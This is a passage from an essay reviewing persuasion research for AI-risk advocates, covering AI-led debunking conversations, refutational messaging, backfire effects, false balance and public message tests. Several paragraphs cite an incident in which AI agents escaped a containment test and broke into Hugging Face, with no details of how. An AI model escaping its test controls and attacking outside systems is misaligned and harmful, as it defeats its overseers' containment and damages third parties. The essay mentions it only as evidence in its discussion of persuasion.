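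So people can change their minds even when told that a speaker disagrees with them, which should encourage an advocate who worries that a disclaimer will ruin her argument. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike an AI company's employee, has no career or reputation at stake. But in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations reduced those beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human.

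The model started from people's own reasons and granted what was true in them, without accepting their conclusion. Suppose a man believes that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. The model can agree that it isn't, then explain that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts. If it instead said "even if the government did blow up the towers, airport security was poor", it would be starting from his conclusion and giving him no reason to abandon it.

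An advocate can do the same with a sceptic who dismisses AI as hype because commercial agents keep failing at simple tasks. She can agree that they often fail, then add that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test meant to contain them, and that unreliable software can still do damage its makers didn't intend. He may answer, as Eric Brandwine did, that the test's security failed, but they would then at least be discussing the evidence.

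### Prejudice, vaccines and climate change

Research on other subjects mostly supports giving people specific answers. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a study of 1,224 people. Conversations with AI reduced belief in these theories, and also improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had initially viewed them unfavourably. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, lists their working paper, which claims that personalised conversations effectively address parents' concerns about vaccinating children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer.

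In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Stasielowicz combined results from 56 samples (27,996 people), covering many methods besides conversations with AI. PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports that effects were larger when the arguments addressed the specific belief researchers then measured. Rebutting myths about vaccines reduced conspiracy beliefs about vaccines, but would probably do little for beliefs about other things. Offering another explanation of the events also seemed to help.

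Facts can also change people's views on a question tied closely to their party. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a large amount of balanced information durably raised Republicans' trust in American elections.

The results for climate change are weaker. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues asked people for their main reservation about climate change. The most common, given by 15%, was that climate change has natural causes. Another 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8% worried about the economic consequences of climate policies. Some people then discussed their reservation with a language model, some read about the scientific consensus, and the rest talked with the model about an unrelated topic. Discussing the reservation substantially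 reduced people's conviction in it, but reading about the consensus did not. The discussion also worked on Republicans, though less than on others. After a month, about 35 to 40% of its effect remained.

The model mostly presented facts. It rarely appealed to people's values or cited sources from their own side, and people changed their minds less when it did. The model may have appealed to values mainly with people who were already resisting the facts, so this doesn't show that such appeals backfire. But it also doesn't support the idea that an advocate has to find the right value before evidence can work.

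Hornsey and colleagues found smaller effects in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*. In their first study, with 949 people, climate sceptics who had short conversations with ChatGPT became slightly less confident in their views and slightly more willing to act. A second study, with 333 people, also found a modest drop in scepticism and a modest rise in support for climate policy. But the effects on scepticism were inconsistent between the studies and didn't last. Doubling the conversation from three rounds to six didn't make it more effective.

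Reservations about climate change may be harder to dislodge than conspiracy theories. Many conspiracy theories rest on a few factual claims, and someone who learns that one of them is false can remember it. Feeling overwhelmed by climate change is as much a mood as a belief, and the next day's news can bring it back. Doubts about AI risk seem to include both kinds. An advocate can correct someone who thinks no AI has ever acted against its makers' wishes, but the effect of a good conversation on someone who is tired of hearing about AI may fade within weeks.

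All these participants had agreed to take part, whereas a real sceptic can leave at any time. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) showed 2,000 people a mock social-media feed in which a language model had rewritten the headlines of climate articles to suit sceptics' outlook, while keeping them accurate. People bookmarked and upvoted more of the rewritten articles, and the effect was strongest among the most sceptical. Those who engaged with the science as a result moved towards the scientific consensus. The researchers changed only the headlines, so sceptics who read on saw the same science as everyone else.

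### Policy support without belief

An advocate who wants a law passed may not care why people support it. The experiments suggest she may be able to win support without changing anyone's mind about the danger, but they also show that researchers who measure only support, or only beliefs about the danger, can easily miss what happens to the other.

Bain's team tried to change what deniers would do and deliberately left their view of climate science alone. In Feinberg and Willer's military experiment, liberals became more likely to think that the military reduces inequality, which helped to explain why they supported spending on it. Nobody had given them a reason to think that the country faced a greater threat. Similarly, a listener can learn that testing rules would catch software that helps fraudsters without changing his view of superintelligence.

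Reframing can sometimes change people's factual beliefs as well. In their review, Feinberg and Willer note that their 2013 purity message raised conservatives' belief in climate change along with their support for environmental laws. Perhaps people accept a cause's factual claims more easily when the cause appeals to them, which would be solution aversion in reverse. Similar work failed to replicate in 2026, so an advocate shouldn't count on this effect.

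Czarnek and colleagues found that their conversations greatly weakened people's specific reservations but improved their general beliefs and attitudes about the climate only a little. But people became more willing to make sacrifices and gave more to a climate charity than those who had read about the consensus. People can apparently do more after losing their main objection, even if they remain broadly unconvinced.

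How much this matters to an advocate depends on the policy. If she wants companies to report serious incidents, a listener's support is useful whether he fears extinction or just dislikes secrecy. For a costly measure, he probably needs to believe in the risk as well. A man who backs a pause in AI development because he expects it to save jobs has a good reason to change sides if an economist convinces him that it will destroy more jobs than it saves.

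### When the experts disagree

Costello's team could count a fall in belief as a success because they had good evidence that the conspiracy theories were false. Climate researchers can likewise treat movement towards the scientific consensus as an improvement. Nobody can yet do this for AI risk. The researchers in Field's survey were divided over whether catastrophic risks are overstated. If an advocate lowers a sceptic's confidence by 15 points, she can't tell from that success whether she has corrected a mistake or introduced one.

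An advocate's evidence also differs in kind from what the model used in the conversations about conspiracy theories. Those conversations failed when the model presented no counterevidence. The advocate has some, such as what the agents did at Hugging Face, and she can use it with a sceptic who is wrong about the facts. But no fact refutes the view that superintelligence is fifty years away. Her reasons for expecting it sooner are extrapolations, as are his for expecting it later.

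An advocate would also usually lack the model's advantage in knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo could draw on decades of research about the moon landings or the Kennedy assassination while talking to people who had mostly read one side. Some AI sceptics are like those people, but others, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, know the subject better than most advocates do. They could use the same method on her and ask what convinced her that AI will escape human control.

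*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment closer to her situation. Researchers recruited 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when investigators still knew very little. Participants who suspected a conspiracy had a five-round conversation with a language model. The conversation lowered their belief by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 and 1.15 in the 2024 paper. Thin evidence may not explain the whole gap, because the topics and models also differed.

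According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the researchers ran a second experiment after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, bringing the total number of participants to 1,514. Their chatbot presented the available evidence, asked questions that made people examine their own reasoning, and said when too little was known to draw a conclusion. In the first experiment, it worked partly by urging caution.

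An advocate can urge a man who is certain that AI is hype to be more cautious. She can ask why he is so sure, answer the points she has evidence on, and say where nobody knows the answer. If he comes to think the danger is possible, she has moved him a long way, to a position they can both defend from what experts currently know. But a sceptic who questioned her in the same way might leave her less sure that AI will kill everyone, and she would have to accept that result as fair too.

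## Experiments on granting or repeating the opposing view

The chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories granted what was true in each person's reasons and then answered the rest. An advocate who says "even if AI is hype" also brings up her listener's view but doesn't say whether it is right. Psychologists have studied how audiences respond when a speaker mentions the other side's case since the Second World War. The response depends a good deal on whether the speaker answers that case.

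### Mentioning the other side

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield gave some US soldiers a one-sided argument on a controversial question, and gave others the same argument with points from the other side included. According to a summary that the Social Science Research Council published in June 1949, including both sides worked better than the one-sided argument on men who had initially opposed the conclusion. It also worked better on more able men, as judged by an army test or years of schooling, whatever their initial opinion. It worked worst on less able men who already agreed, and may have made them agree slightly less.

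Sceptics about AI risk start out opposed, so this result suggests that acknowledging their side may help an advocate persuade them. But the experiment only compared including the opposing arguments with leaving them out, so it doesn't show whether the advocate also has to answer them.

Later researchers distinguished messages that rebut the opposing view from those that only mention it. Suppose a speaker says, "Some people think AI can't be dangerous because it makes silly mistakes." Her message is refutational if she then explains how unreliable software can still do serious damage, and non-refutational if she just moves on to her next point. When Allen combined the existing studies in 1991, he found that refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, while non-refutational messages were less persuasive. He also tested the army study's suggestion that the effect depends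 on whether the audience is already favourable, and his results didn't support it.

Daniel O'Keefe's meta-analysis of 1999 was much larger. It covered 107 studies from 50 years of research, with 20,111 participants, according to the popular summary *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. On topics other than advertising, speakers who raised objections and answered them were both more persuasive and more credible than speakers who gave only their own side. Speakers who raised objections and left them standing were less persuasive, and no more credible. (In advertisements, answering objections made no clear difference, though few studies had looked.)

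The result on credibility suggests that listeners give a speaker credit for answering an objection but little for just mentioning it, so conceding a point probably won't make her seem much fairer. Allen's results also offer little support for the idea that an unanswered objection does no harm with a sceptic who already holds it. AI risk doesn't seem to be an exception, since unanswered counterarguments lowered concern in a poll by AI Impacts.

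These average differences are small. Across 1,149 studies of 30 choices about how to write a message, including whether to mention the other side, the typical correlation between the choice and persuasiveness was about 0.10, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in people's responses. The option that usually works better could easily do worse in a particular case. An advocate who thinks one of these forms is more honest therefore gives up little persuasiveness by choosing it.

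### Which objection "even if" answers

"Even if AI is hype, companies should test it properly" is hard to classify because the sceptic's remark about hype can be an objection to two conclusions. He may mean that a testing rule would be pointless. If so, the advocate answers him by explaining that badly tested systems do harm whether or not people overrate them. Her message is then a refutational argument for the rule, and the meta-analyses suggest that it should work better than one that never mentions hype.

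But he may mean that AI will never threaten anyone's life. In that case she has raised his objection without refuting it, which makes her message non-refutational as an argument that AI is dangerous. Her sentence could therefore win his support for the rule and also make him slightly less worried about AI. I am extrapolating, because the studies compared how well messages supported the conclusion they argued for, and her sentence doesn't argue that AI is dangerous.

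A short disclaimer such as "I don't think it is hype" doesn't fully solve this, because it contradicts the objection without giving any reason to reject it. To answer the objection, she would have to add evidence, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which might take only one more sentence.

### Whether contradicting people hardens them

Someone arguing with a person who dismisses AI risk may avoid contradicting them for fear of making them more certain. This fear comes largely from a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave people factual information about the absence of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and conservatives who read it became more convinced that such weapons had been found. Psychologists call this a backfire effect.

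The evidence for the backfire effect was thin from the start. According to the Graph Paper Diaries blog post *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”*, the participants were about 130 college students, only a quarter of them conservatives. *Processing political misinformation* notes that the effect appeared in 2005 but not when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006, when the correction moved conservatives towards the facts. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war mattered less to conservatives by then. *Processing political misinformation* also reports two new experiments, in which people's belief in false political claims stayed lower after an explanation than before it.

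Wood and Porter (2018), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the backfire effect much more widely, with about 10,100 people and 52 issues. While that work was under way, they told Poynter (2016) that months of experiments had produced no consistent evidence of it. People across the political spectrum generally moved at least partway towards the facts, though they were still partisan and especially willing to accept corrections that contradicted the other side. According to Brewminate's *Talking to science deniers is not entirely hopeless*, even the researchers whose results made the backfire effect famous no longer embrace it.

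These experiments suggest that telling a sceptic he is wrong is unlikely to entrench his view. They are weaker evidence that it will change his mind, because they tested corrections of factual claims, and "AI is hype" is partly a forecast.

### Whether repeating a claim spreads it

Another fear is that contradicting a claim spreads it, because the speaker has to repeat it. People tend to believe a statement more when it is familiar, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Listeners who hear "AI is not just hype" might remember "hype" and forget "not". This would be a psychological version of the problem Mary Kate McGowan describes as trying to unring a bell.

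An unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz seemed to show that repeating a myth to correct it can lead people to believe it. They gave people a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, readers misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts, and they thought less of the vaccine than people who had never seen the flyer. Because of such worries, researchers advised educators and journalists to avoid repeating myths when correcting them.

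Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, describe later evidence against the advice to avoid repeating myths. When Cameron and colleagues used the same flyer and tested people a week later, it reduced misconceptions more than any other format they tried, and a version that gave only the facts reduced them least. Ecker and other co-authors had also found that a correction worked better when it repeated the myth, perhaps because people notice the conflict between the two. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* also reports a failed attempt to reproduce an earlier finding that repeating vaccine myths backfired.

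Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick then tested the case where repeating a claim seemed most likely to backfire, when people first hear the claim from its correction. Their three experiments had 1,718 participants and used claims that hardly anyone knew. In the first experiment, some people saw only a false claim with the word "FALSE" and a red cross beside it. This label gave them no explanation to remember, so if familiarity could make a correction backfire, it should have done so here. Overall, a week after reading a correction, people held no stronger misconceptions than those who had never seen the claims.

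In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023), Prike, Blackley and colleagues tested 1,156 people with invented news stories. In one story, a football club drops its star player from an important match, and the chairman says the reason was not a failed drug test, which nobody in the story had mentioned. Denials like this didn't make readers rely more on the false explanation, either immediately or a week later. But when the researchers chose stories that would make people distrust the correction, they found mixed evidence that it could backfire.

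One suggested explanation for why a denial can backfire fits Grice's account of conversation. If someone denies a claim nobody has made, hearers wonder why he brought it up and may decide it is partly true. When a sceptic has just called AI hype, the advocate's reason for denying it is obvious. An AI company's chief executive who opens a speech with "this isn't a sales pitch" is in a worse position, because nobody has accused him of making one yet and many listeners won't believe him.

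In all these experiments, somebody marks the claim as false. The bare "even if it is hype" repeats a claim without marking it, so nothing would counter the illusory truth effect. This probably matters little with the sceptic himself, because Ecker and colleagues expect most of the gain in familiarity to come from the first few times a person encounters a claim, and he has heard this one often. It could matter more for other listeners who haven't made up their minds. A disclaimer would mark the claim as one the speaker rejects, and Ecker's result with the red cross suggests that even a very short one might be enough to prevent the harm.

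### One expert from each side

Audiences also judge what experts think partly by which experts they hear. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether hearing one person from each side distorts that judgment. Complaints about newspaper coverage of climate science helped prompt the study.

In Koehler's second study, 393 people each read a statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. Most of the panel (93%) agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. These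 participants knew how Koehler had picked the comments and could see the exact percentages on the same screen.

The comments still misled people on issues where the economists largely agreed. Those who read one comment from each side thought there was less agreement, and were less likely to think there was enough of it to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the divided issues.

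Koehler found a similar pattern with film reviews. People who read the best and worst review of each film, alongside a count of all the reviews, were worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect was modest in two experiments, around 0.3 standard deviations. It rose to about 0.6 in a third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could hardly skip it. News audiences probably pay more attention to a quarrel between two guests than to a percentage, so the effect could be larger outside the laboratory.

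Imundo and Rapp (2021) found a similar result for climate change in three experiments. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimate of how much experts agree, even when they also read the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that if 99 doctors recommended life-saving surgery and one disagreed, most people would listen to the 99, but the news often pairs one climate scientist with one denier.

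Adding scientists to a panel may not reduce an opponent's influence on viewers. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people mock television discussions about a vaccine. They found no evidence that a panel of five supporters and one opponent protected viewers better than a panel of three supporters and three opponents. Viewers who first read a short explanation of false balance were less affected by the opponent, but the researchers caution that this may hold only for highly educated people like the students they tested.

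Giving both sides equal time is false balance only when expert opinion is lopsided. The researchers in Severin Field's survey were divided over whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, so that question is more like the minimum wage than the carbon tax. A broadcaster who pairs a worried AI researcher with a sceptical one therefore represents expert opinion on it fairly well, and an advocate who complained of false balance would mislead the audience. The complaint would be more reasonable if a programme presented experts as evenly split on whether the risks need any technical research, since most of Field's respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

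Koehler's results raise a problem for advocates who hold back. If people judge expert opinion from the few experts they hear, a frightened researcher who says only "even if it is hype" may sound like one more expert who isn't alarmed. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour similarly complained about people whose public statements are milder than their private fears.

### Whether to answer at all

Advocates sometimes have to decide whether to share a platform with an opponent. Schmid and Betsch studied this choice in 2019, in six experiments with 1,773 people. In five of them, participants read or heard an interview with an opponent of vaccination against dysomeria, an invented disease. The other experiment was about climate change. After the opponent spoke, a supporter of the science gave the facts, exposed the flaw in the opponent's reasoning, did both, or didn't appear.

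Mr Miller says, for example, that nobody should have to take a vaccine unless it is 100% safe. A speaker who rebuts the topic cites the vaccine's excellent safety record. A speaker who rebuts the technique points out that Miller is asking for something impossible, because neither aspirin nor heart surgery is 100% safe. Schmid and Betsch list four other techniques for denying well-established science: relying on fake experts, alleging conspiracies, choosing evidence selectively, and misrepresenting it or reasoning badly from it.

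Attitudes and intentions suffered most when nobody replied to Miller. Giving the facts protected people's intention to get vaccinated or act on climate change by about 0.33 standard deviations, and exposing Miller's technique protected it by about 0.31. Doing both was no better than doing one. The replies didn't backfire, even among American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines. Miller influenced these groups most, and exploratory analyses suggested that they also benefited most from a reply. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* finds that a rude tone matters little, though an advocate who will meet the same sceptic again may have other reasons to be polite.

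The replies mostly limited the damage, and in five of the six experiments audiences usually still ended up less favourable to the science than they had been before the discussion. Schmid and Betsch therefore recommend taking part if the discussion will go ahead anyway, and staying away if a refusal would get it cancelled. They measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they can't tell how long the benefit of replying lasts.

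They also distinguish denial from scepticism, which they regard as a necessary part of science. An AI sceptic such as Arvind Narayanan isn't denying an established result, so it makes no sense to get a debate with him cancelled to protect the audience, who may well learn something true from him. The advice to answer on the facts is still useful, and an advocate who stays away leaves Narayanan's case unanswered.

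Exposing an opponent's rhetorical techniques is riskier in a dispute about AI. If a sceptic says that governments should do nothing until somebody proves that AI will kill people, his opponent can fairly reply that he is asking for the impossible. But he can say the same to anyone who wants companies to prove that their systems could never cause a disaster, which is very close to what Mr Miller demands of the vaccine. Either side may be right that the other is demanding impossible proof and still be wrong about AI.

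### What listeners think the speaker believes

These experiments measured whether people agreed with a message, what they thought experts believed, or how credible they found the speaker. An advocate who says "even if it is hype" might be rated credible and still leave her listener with a false idea of what she thinks. He might even rate her as more credible because he mistakenly thinks she shares his view.

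In *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002), O'Keefe examined a closely related question, whether speakers are more persuasive when they are less explicit about their overall conclusion. Researchers have compared, for instance, AIDS public-service announcements that recommend condoms with ones that leave viewers to draw that conclusion. *Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) reports that two meta-analyses, one by O'Keefe and one by Cruz, found an advantage for stating the conclusion openly, although one advertising study found the opposite.

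This is mildly encouraging for candid advocates. The advocate who says "even if" does state her conclusion openly, that companies should test their products. But she withholds her belief about how dangerous AI is, and these studies don't show what happens when a speaker does that.

In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba and guess what each writer really thought. Readers attributed pro-Castro views to the writers of pro-Castro essays, and still did so to some extent when they knew that the writer had not chosen which side to argue. The setting was different, but the result gives advocates reason to doubt that everyone will recognise a borrowed premise as borrowed. It doesn't show that disclaimers fail, because the essay writers never told readers what they themselves believed.

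Researchers could test this directly and cheaply. They could ask someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% to argue for a testing rule in three ways: with "even if it is hype" alone, with the same words and a disclaimer, and by stating her fear in full. Each sceptic would hear one version, then say whether they support the rule, how worried they are about AI, and what chance of catastrophe they think the speaker would give. The answers to the last question would show how far each version misled them. Finally, the researchers could reveal her real figure and ask the sceptics whether they would listen to her again, since an advocate who wants to keep sceptics' trust needs to know how they react when they find out.

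## Tests of AI risk messages on the public

Most research on persuading doubtful audiences concerns climate change, vaccines or conspiracy theories. Only a few studies have tested messages about AI risk itself, and they measured different things. Some researchers asked people how likely a catastrophe was before and after presenting them with an argument. Others asked which message would get people to sign a petition, or had them turn a dial as they listened to a script. Several of these researchers want the public to worry more about AI, which is a reason to look closely at their designs.

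### Arguments with the objections attached

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four 2024 polls of about 570 Americans in total. The pollsters had collected arguments that AI is dangerous and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. Each respondent estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Respondents then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

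In the first poll, people were much more likely to lower their estimate of the risk than to raise it, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. The pollsters now attribute this to the counterarguments they had listed under each argument. Among people who saw the counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. In the main round, which had 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

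This fits O'Keefe's finding that a message is less persuasive when it raises objections without answering them. But the pollsters compared different rounds and didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so something else may have changed between rounds. The rise in the main round may also be due to chance. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 7% of the time. And people who lowered their estimates after reading a good counterargument may have been right to do so.

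One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The pollsters introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. A listener's telling an advocate that she has made a good point is therefore weak evidence that the listener now thinks the risk is higher.

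The appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader of the post suggested that this was because the expert figure was lower than many participants' own estimates. The argument said that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, with 5% as an example, but participants' estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who says 24% and then learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate. Advocates who want to quote experts would benefit from asking for the listener's own estimate first.

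The arguments that did best were about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, for example because people get hold of catastrophic tools or events move too fast. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent did less well. If that difference is real, the first kind of argument should help with listeners who think of AI as a tool, because an advocate can argue that tools are dangerous without first persuading those listeners that AI will have its own goals.

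Researchers get much larger effects when they ask people whether a text has changed their minds. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four short readings and asked how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. Of these, 79% reported more concern, while 20% of the people in AI Impacts' main round raised their estimates. The texts differed too, but Wilson practically invited people to report a change, and he had no comparison group. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family. As in Field's experiment on AI researchers, the effects of the four readings didn't differ significantly.

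### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest and best controlled of these tests, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They wanted to check the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from what AI is doing now. Between February and June 2024 they ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons, balanced for ideology and gender.

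Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups in their experiment would read about different topics in the same style. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

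The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. So a few blunt headlines made readers slightly more worried about catastrophe, but readers remained more worried about immediate harms throughout.

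The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who read about extinction expected immediate harms to matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result just missed significance after the correction, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines even raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

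An advocate can cite this to a listener who fears that her warnings will make the public forget about deepfakes. It doesn't answer Jack Stilgoe's worry about regulation, because legislatures have limited time, even though people can rate two dangers highly at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, says the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also don't show how long the extra worry lasts.

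Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found a side effect that Hoes and Gilardi's ratings wouldn't have detected. They mainly studied whether articles affect readers' opinions by describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model thinks. To check that reading could shift opinions at all, they also gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed.

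The researchers compared this group's answers only with its own earlier ones. They also asked different questions about testing and control the second time, which could explain some of the change. But if frightening articles do make people doubt safety tests, someone listening to an advocate for a testing rule may agree that AI is terrifying and conclude that testing it is a waste of time. The advocate would have to explain what a better test could find and who could stop the release of a system that failed it.

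A team member at the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to talk about social issues, wrote *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* for The Contrarian. The article argues that talk of either an unavoidable apocalypse or unstoppable progress makes regulation seem hopeless. It also objects to describing the agents that attacked Hugging Face as characters with motives, because people then think about punishing the agents rather than regulating the company. Hou and colleagues' main experiment is reassuring on this second point, because describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to how much responsibility readers gave developers for harm. The first point is still a good reason to say "AI could kill everyone unless governments act" rather than just "AI will kill everyone", provided the advocate believes that governments could prevent it.

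### Messages that people say would move them to act

John Sherman's side roads and Transformer's coalition both assume that ordinary people care more about jobs and children than about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues set out to test this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They work for the Seismic Foundation (which campaigns on AI), Blue State (a campaign agency) and the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank). They want protection against both catastrophic AI and everyday harms, and were looking for messages that would get people to demand it.

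In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last.

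This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call everything important. But it gives only relative scores, which don't show how many of the 18 messages, if any, would move people to act. The study had no control group that saw no messages, didn't measure anyone's opinions before and after, and didn't check whether anybody signed anything. People may also be poor judges of what would get them to write to a politician.

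Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one odd message, in which somebody says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was zero, meaning people picked its other messages as best about as often as worst. Different messages about extinction might also have done better or worse.

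Existential risk was the worst or second worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's summary slightly overstates the result in calling it the worst across all demographics. The jobs theme was successful, but the focus groups showed a limitation. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. An advocate who opens with jobs may therefore worry listeners but lead them to retrain rather than take political action.

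Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages partly by distance. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people can't connect it with their own lives, whereas any parent can imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for this explanation in the case of AI. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on two other subjects by having people write a story, with an AI system's help, about how cuts to science funding or an attack on satellites would affect their own lives. On both subjects, people who wrote these stories felt closer to the issue than people who read an expert's story or wrote about something unrelated.

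Support for policy rose by more than half a standard deviation in the satellite experiment. In the science experiment, it rose by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and did not differ significantly from support after the unrelated writing. So making a danger feel close doesn't reliably change what people want done about it. An advocate could help a listener vividly picture an AI takeover without making him any keener on regulation.

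Trippenbach and colleagues want advocates to go beyond jobs and children. They hope that public anger over everyday harms will lead to testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which would also help prevent catastrophe. They admit that the anger could instead lead to age limits on chatbots and then fade. Their message test doesn't show which outcome is more likely, because it measured what would motivate people to act but not which policies they would accept as enough.

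### Focus groups before and after a real incident

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who registered their reactions on dials. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) concludes that one storyline works for all four groups. The storyline starts with problems people already have, moves to recent signs of trouble and then to possible catastrophes, and ends with specific rules. The summary does not give the number of participants or name a client.

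The first script, tested on 28 and 29 July, supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The firm then replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test and attacked Hugging Face. In the August groups, the same catastrophes no longer struck people as implausible fearmongering. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

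Engagious attributes the improvement to the real example, which is plausible, but it also changed other parts of the script. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't accept about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The two rounds were weeks apart, and no group heard a script without the catastrophe section. The improvement could come from any of these changes, or from differences between the participants in the two rounds.

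The speaker's admission that her story sounds like science fiction is the closest these tests come to a concession. She sincerely grants something the listener is probably thinking, then answers it with a real event. Participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and the firm thinks the admission gave them a familiar reference point. This mildly supports skluug's view that advocates needn't avoid the comparison. It doesn't show how people would react to "even if it is hype", which grants something the speaker doesn't believe.

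An advocate who tells the Hugging Face story also has to tell it fairly. A focus group participant who is horrified by it may later read Eric Brandwine's view that the controls were at fault, or learn that nobody was hurt. If the advocate has already mentioned both, the participant has less reason to feel manipulated.

Engagious had found in the first round that people backed six specific measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and stronger controls on exporting AI chips. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of any particular rule. Some liberals doubted that regulators could do the job, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. An advocate who wants only these measures may not need to mention extinction, although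 people in a group who have just heard a list of dangers may be unusually willing to approve remedies.

The firm also tested a script for the other side, and reports that the script's promises about health, food and the economy had little effect. This is weak evidence about how advocates would do against real opponents, who would write their own script.

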